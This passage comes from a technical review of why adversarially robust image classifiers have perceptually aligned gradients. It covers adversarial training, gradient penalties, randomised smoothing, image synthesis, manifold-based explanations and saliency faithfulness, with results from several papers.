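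A linear two-class classifier suggests why. Here the gradient-sign step solves the inner problem exactly. With the label $y$ equal to 1 or −1, the worst-case loss is

$$\log\Big(1 + e^{\,\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| \,-\, y(w \cdot x + b)}\Big)$$

In adversarial training, each weight $w_i$ reduces the classifier's margin by $\epsilon |w_i|$ on every image. Training keeps the weight only if it adds more than that to the margin on images that are hard to classify, so the classifier learns to ignore pixels that contribute little. An ordinary penalty on the sum of absolute weights has a similar effect, but it still applies in full once the classifier is confident, whereas the reduction in margin then has less effect on the loss. Applying such a penalty to the first layer of a maxout network left it with over 5% training error even with a coefficient of 0.0025, while adversarial training worked well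 with $\epsilon = 0.25$.

In the haze example, this penalty can turn an unreadable gradient into a readable one. Let the signal be 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let the haze be normally distributed with a variance of 4. The cancelling weights $(1, -1)$ classify every clean image correctly, but an attacker can shift their score by $2\epsilon$, which is enough to make every image misclassified once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.5. The weights $(1, 0)$ allow a shift of only $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.6$ they classify 58% of attacked images and 69% of clean ones correctly, and no other linear weights do better under attack. Adversarial training therefore replaces the filter with the signal's pattern, but the resulting detector no longer corrects for haze.

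### From a gradient penalty to image synthesis

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, got readable gradients without perturbing any training images. They added the squared length of the loss gradient to the training loss:

$$L(x, y) + \lambda \, \lVert \nabla_x L(x, y) \rVert^2$$

If the loss changes slowly in every direction, no small perturbation can raise it much. Eleven people looked at digits that had fooled an ordinary network, a penalised network, or a network trained by distillation, which is a different defence. They named the two labels they found most plausible. The table shows how often they put the attack's target first, and how often they found the network's mistake reasonable.

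| Images and judgement | Gradient penalty | Ordinary | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits: target first | 16.4% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Handwritten digits: reasonable mistake | 41.8% | 26.0% | 23.5% |
| House numbers: target first | 46.3% | 40.0% | 1.7% |
| House numbers: reasonable mistake | 81.5% | 63.3% | 25.4% |

The differences favour the penalised network but are uncertain. Each percentage comes from only about 55 judgements, and the p-values for the difference in reasonable mistakes between the ordinary and penalised networks were 0.07 and 0.08. A mistake also counted as reasonable if the participant couldn't recognise any digit in the image, which is little evidence that the perturbation showed the target. The attack on handwritten digits keeps changing pixels until it succeeds or the change reaches a high limit, so a more resistant network probably received larger changes,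 which are easier to see.

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues removed that last difficulty by allowing the same total change for every network. They started from test images and followed the loss gradient much further than the attacks used in training had. Ordinary networks produced noisy versions of the original, while the images from adversarially trained networks could often pass for members of another class. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks also followed edges in the photographs, with only clipping and rescaling for display. Their explanation is that a network trained to ignore the changes in $\Delta$, which people also ignore, has to respond to something closer to what people respond to.

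A year later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used such gradients to generate images. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 adversarially, drew a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the chosen class, and followed the gradient to reduce the loss for that class. This is activation maximisation without the penalties, random shifts or wave coordinates that Olah and colleagues had needed. They used the same classifier to fill in missing regions of images, turn sketches into animals, and sharpen small photographs.

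On ImageNet, the images made by Santurkar and colleagues had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then the leading image generator, and 332 for real photographs. The score is higher when a standard classifier labels the images with confidence. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which transfer between networks and so are likely to score well. Their images did much worse than BigGAN's on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). The starting image also acts much like a prior, supplying some of the class's typical colours and layout. The network used to generate the images was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, so a network can produce images of a class without classifying it well.

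The method turned horses into zebras by adding stripes, but it didn't give meaningful results with classifiers trained against perturbations limited per pixel. Santurkar and colleagues attribute such failures to the classifiers relying on the background instead of the animal. If that is right, the failed images are still useful for seeing what the network had learned.

Later work used robust gradients to steer other generators, including diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), a diffusion model produced better images when a robust classifier guided it towards a class than when an ordinary one did.

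### Whether robustness is the cause

Readable gradients might be a side effect of the adversarial training procedure. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, therefore tried randomised smoothing, which makes a network robust by averaging its output over noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x + \xi)\big]$$

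A ResNet-50 was trained on photographs with added noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$, half the range from black to white. Following its averaged gradient for a class produced images that resembled the class but often lacked overall coherence. For instance, a solar dish came out as several overlapping dishes. With $\sigma = 0.25$ the method scattered features across the picture, and with $\sigma = 1$ it tended to produce a single object.

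This seems to conflict with Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that training on noise barely helps. Much of the difference comes from the size of the noise relative to the attack. Along any fixed direction, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel has a typical size of $\sigma$. Randomly changing each of a digit's 784 pixels up or down by 0.25 therefore gives noise with a typical size of 0.25 along the attack's direction, while the attack had a length of 7. Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.5$ covers attacks with a length of roughly 0.5, which is enough to fool an ordinary ImageNet network.

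SmoothGrad computes the same averaged gradient, so part of the improvement may come from averaging at test time and not from what the network learned. Kaur and colleagues judged their images by eye, and maximised the average logit instead of minimising the usual loss because the results looked more compelling. Their experiment shows that adversarial training isn't necessary for aligned gradients, but it doesn't separate the effect of robustness from that of smoothness.

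A network doesn't have to be very robust to have recognisable gradients. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks against attacks of different strengths, measured by how many brightness steps each colour value could change.

| Limit during training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, 4-step limit | Accuracy, 8-step limit |
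|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

Even with a limit of one step, the gradients matched the objects in the photographs, and large perturbations often turned one animal into another. This network was as accurate as the ordinary one, but its accuracy fell to 4.5% under the stronger attack. *MAGIC* (2022) synthesises images with a weakly trained classifier of this kind because such a classifier is still accurate.

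The reverse experiment is Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* They trained networks only on clean images, but added a term that rewards each class's gradient for pointing in a chosen direction $g_c(x)$:

$$L(x, y) + \lambda \sum_c \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x z_c(x),\, g_c(x)\big)\Big)$$

Nobody knows the correct directions, so they tried several. The simplest was $g_c(x) = r_c - x$, which points from the image to a representative $r_c$ of the class, such as one arbitrary training image or the class average. A more principled choice came from a diffusion model, which estimates how to change an image to make it more probable. Subtracting the direction for images in general from the direction for images of class $c$ leaves the part that makes the image more like $c$:

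$$\nabla_x \log p(c \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, both without attack and under AutoAttack.

| Training | ResNet-18: clean | Length 0.5 | 8 steps per value | Transformer: clean | Length 0.5 | 8 steps per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
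| Towards one image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% | 78.1% | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| Towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% | 79.0% | 13.7% | 0.2% |
| Diffusion directions | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
| Adversarial, limit on length | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% | 72.8% | 43.0% | 8.1% |

Aligning the gradients made both architectures more robust, and increasing $\lambda$ improved both alignment and robustness. The simple directions helped the transformer much less. The diffusion directions also contain information that a second, generative model has learned about the images, so their success with the transformer isn't due to alignment alone.

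Rewarding a network for the direction of its gradient can make it less sensitive, even though the cosine ignores the gradient's length. The two-pixel example of boundary tilting shows how. Turning the tilted weights $(1, 10)$ towards the difference between the classes removes the 10 without changing any score in the data, and the gradient's length falls from about 10 to 1. A gradient that points from one class to the other only has to be steep enough to separate their scores across the gap between them. In a two-dimensional test by Ganz and colleagues, their method moved the boundary away from the data, and accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 75.5%.

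In this argument, robustness seems to depend on gradients aligning with differences in the data, which happen to be visible in photographs but need not be. Suppose we shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way and train a fully connected network, whose architecture makes no use of pixel order. Pointing its gradients towards the shuffled class averages should make it just as robust as the same method would with unshuffled images, although nobody could recognise anything in the gradients.

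*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) proposes evaluating robustness by the structural alignment of gradients. If this measure resembles visual alignment, Aggarwal and colleagues' results suggest caution, because their weakest network had readable gradients but still failed on over 95% of images under the 8-step attack.

### Gradients near the data

Two groups have tried to explain the alignment geometrically. Both assume that natural images occupy only a thin, curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. Moving along this surface turns one plausible image into another, while moving off it adds something no photograph contains.

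Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, propose that adversarial training keeps the gradient close to this surface. They trained a generative model to compress and redraw images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures, and used the distance between an image and its redrawn version to estimate how far the image lies from the surface. Adversarial examples for robust networks lay closer than those for ordinary networks, and training against stronger attacks brought them closer still. However, such a model may redraw smooth changes better than speckle, so smoothness alone could account for some of the difference.

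They conjecture that adversarial training undoes boundary tilting. A tilted boundary makes the gradient point off the surface. An attacker can exploit the tilt, so training against the attacker removes it. If the conjecture is right, stronger training should keep improving the gradients. This held in a two-dimensional example, but they leave a deeper test to future work.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, make the relation exact. They call a network off-manifold robust if noise that leads off the surface changes its output much less than noise in general. For small noise $u$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the output changes by about $u \cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient. The average squared change is $\sigma^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$, and the part of the noise that leads off the surface contributes $\sigma^2 \lVert g_{\text{off}}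 \rVert^2$, so

$$\frac{\text{effect of off-manifold noise}}{\text{effect of all noise}} = \frac{\lVert g_{\text{off}} \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

The right side is the share of the gradient that points off the surface. For the tilted weights $(1, 10)$ it is 100/101, or about 99%, and for $(1, 0)$ it is zero. Off-manifold robustness and on-manifold gradients are therefore the same property, and the theorem by itself doesn't explain why robust networks have it.

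Robust training penalises sensitivity equally in every direction, but sensitivity helps reduce the classification loss only in directions where the data differ. Sensitivity in any other direction increases the penalty without reducing the loss. Srinivas and colleagues report that networks trained with a gradient penalty, randomised smoothing or adversarial training are all off-manifold robust. They also measured how closely a network's gradients resemble those of a generative model, and found that this correlates well with off-manifold robustness.

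Srinivas and colleagues make two predictions that differ from Kim and colleagues'. First, the gradient should omit anything irrelevant to the label, such as a background that varies independently of the animal, even though changing it would still give a plausible photograph. They call the relevant part the signal manifold. Second, more robustness should help only up to a point, because a network that is too insensitive also loses its response to the signal. They identify three regimes of robustness (weak, well-matched and excessive), which differ in accuracy and alignment.

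The argument for the first prediction is that the best possible classifier has gradients only on the signal. This doesn't follow from their definition of a distractor alone, which covers any pixels that are independent of the label. The haze pixel is independent of the label, yet the best detector gives it a weight of −1. They also hypothesise that gradients are readable exactly when they lie on the signal manifold. But in the scrambled version of Tsipras and colleagues' artificial data, every weak input carries signal and the best weights still look like static. The account fits photographs better than these examples, perhaps because objects in photographs are large, visible and mostly separate from their backgrounds.

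### Readable gradients and relevant pixels

A gradient on the image manifold may look right and still highlight the wrong pixels. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind saliency maps that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the answer. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, made one dataset that kept only the top $k$ percent and another that kept only the bottom $k$ percent, and trained a new network on each. DiffROAR is the difference in accuracy:

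$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest. Ordinary fully connected networks did no better than random on pictures of clothing but scored above zero on house numbers. Adversarially trained networks scored above zero on all four datasets, and higher when they had trained against stronger attacks. As with ROAR, though, the shape of the remaining pixels can itself help the new network classify the image.

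Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the relevant pixels are known. Each image has two halves, stacked in random order. One half contains a 0 or a 1, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their answers. But the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both halves, while the robust networks' highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always on top, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit.

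In feature leakage, the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. A theorem shows that this can occur in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. The theorem assumes data in which the signal can appear in half of the positions and the other half contain only noise. At least one of the classifiers with the largest margin then has a gradient that is the same size at every position where the signal can appear and zero elsewhere. The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists, but a trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

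That experiment used ten inputs. One of the first five equals the label, 1 or −1, and all the others are zero. The sum of the first five inputs classifies perfectly, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions. Shah and colleagues leave open how adversarial training prevents leakage, but this example suggests an answer. An attacker who may change each input by 0.35 can shift the sum by $5 \times 0.35 = 1.75$, enough to reverse the prediction. A network can resist by ignoring any input smaller than 0.4 in size. The signal still passes this threshold when the attack reduces it to 0.65, but the four empty positions never do, so the gradient is nonzero only at the signal. Shah and colleagues' adversarially trained network had gradients of this kind.

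The ordinary network's gradient correctly shows what would change its score, including putting a value into an empty position. A saliency map, however, is supposed to show what the network responded to in this image. In robust networks, the gradient comes closer to showing this.

Kim and colleagues also ran two removal tests on CIFAR-10, ROAR and a variant that deletes the least important pixels. Stronger adversarial training improved gradients on both tests, except for the plain gradient of networks trained against length-limited attacks on the second test. With the same exception, scores fell almost steadily as clean accuracy rose. So there seems to be a trade-off between accuracy and gradient quality, as in the haze example. It may be mild at first, since Aggarwal and colleagues' weakest robust network lost no accuracy. In a related test on bird photographs, their weakest robust network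 also gave the best heat maps for finding the bird, with 77.9% of boxes correct, compared with 60.4% for an ordinary network and 69.9% for the most robust one.

### A robust network is a different network

These results concern the robust network's own features. A robust copy of an ordinary network has different weights because it was trained differently, so its gradients can't be assumed to show the original's features. In a linear classifier of 5s and 7s, Tsipras and colleagues found that ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. They also made a classifier robust with ordinary training, just by removing the weakly correlated pixels beforehand.

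In the earlier example, the camera left a texture one brightness step deep in the cat photographs. An attacker who may change each pixel by one step can erase that texture, so a robust copy of the network learns to rely on ears and fur instead. The copy's gradients would show ears and fur, and an auditor who trusted them would conclude that the original network recognises cats in a sensible way, when it would still be responding to the camera's texture. Comparing the two networks' accuracy wouldn't reveal the difference either, because the ears may predict the label as well as the texture does in the test photographs.

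This is why pullbacks, which leave the original network's weights unchanged, would be valuable if they proved faithful. The objection matters less for someone free to choose which network to deploy, because they can use the robust network and accept some loss of accuracy.

### Perturbations that change what people see

If a robust network's perturbations contain features that people recognise, they should also influence people more than an ordinary network's do. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), by Gaziv and colleagues, tested this with perturbations small enough that researchers had presumed people's judgements would be stable. Perturbations found with robust networks strongly disrupted how people categorised the images, and could also push people's judgements towards a chosen category. Earlier work had found that sites in biological visual systems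 are unexpectedly sensitive to small image changes predicted by robust networks.

This result contrasts strikingly with the few percentage points that Veerabadran and colleagues found, but the two experiments limited changes differently. A limit on total length lets an attacker concentrate the change on a few important pixels, where people may easily see it, so these perturbations needn't be invisible. The experiment does show that a robust network can be used to find changes of small total length that move an image from one category to another for people as well as for the network. This is much stronger evidence of shared features than people's ability to name a picture afterwards.

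Networks can also help find images on which people disagree. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generates images near the boundaries between a network's classes, on the hypothesis that different people will see different things in them. It also uses a limited amount of behavioural data to fit networks to these differences.

Recent work on vision-language models supports a similar conclusion, although it concerns similarity judgements instead of gradients. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) uses CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions, to measure how similar two images look. For one convolutional version, adversarial training raised the average score from 87.2% to 90.6% on unaltered images. Under two kinds of attack, the score rose from zero to 74.3% and 66.1%. The first improvement suggests that robust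 training can bring a network's measure of similarity closer to people's judgements even on unaltered images.
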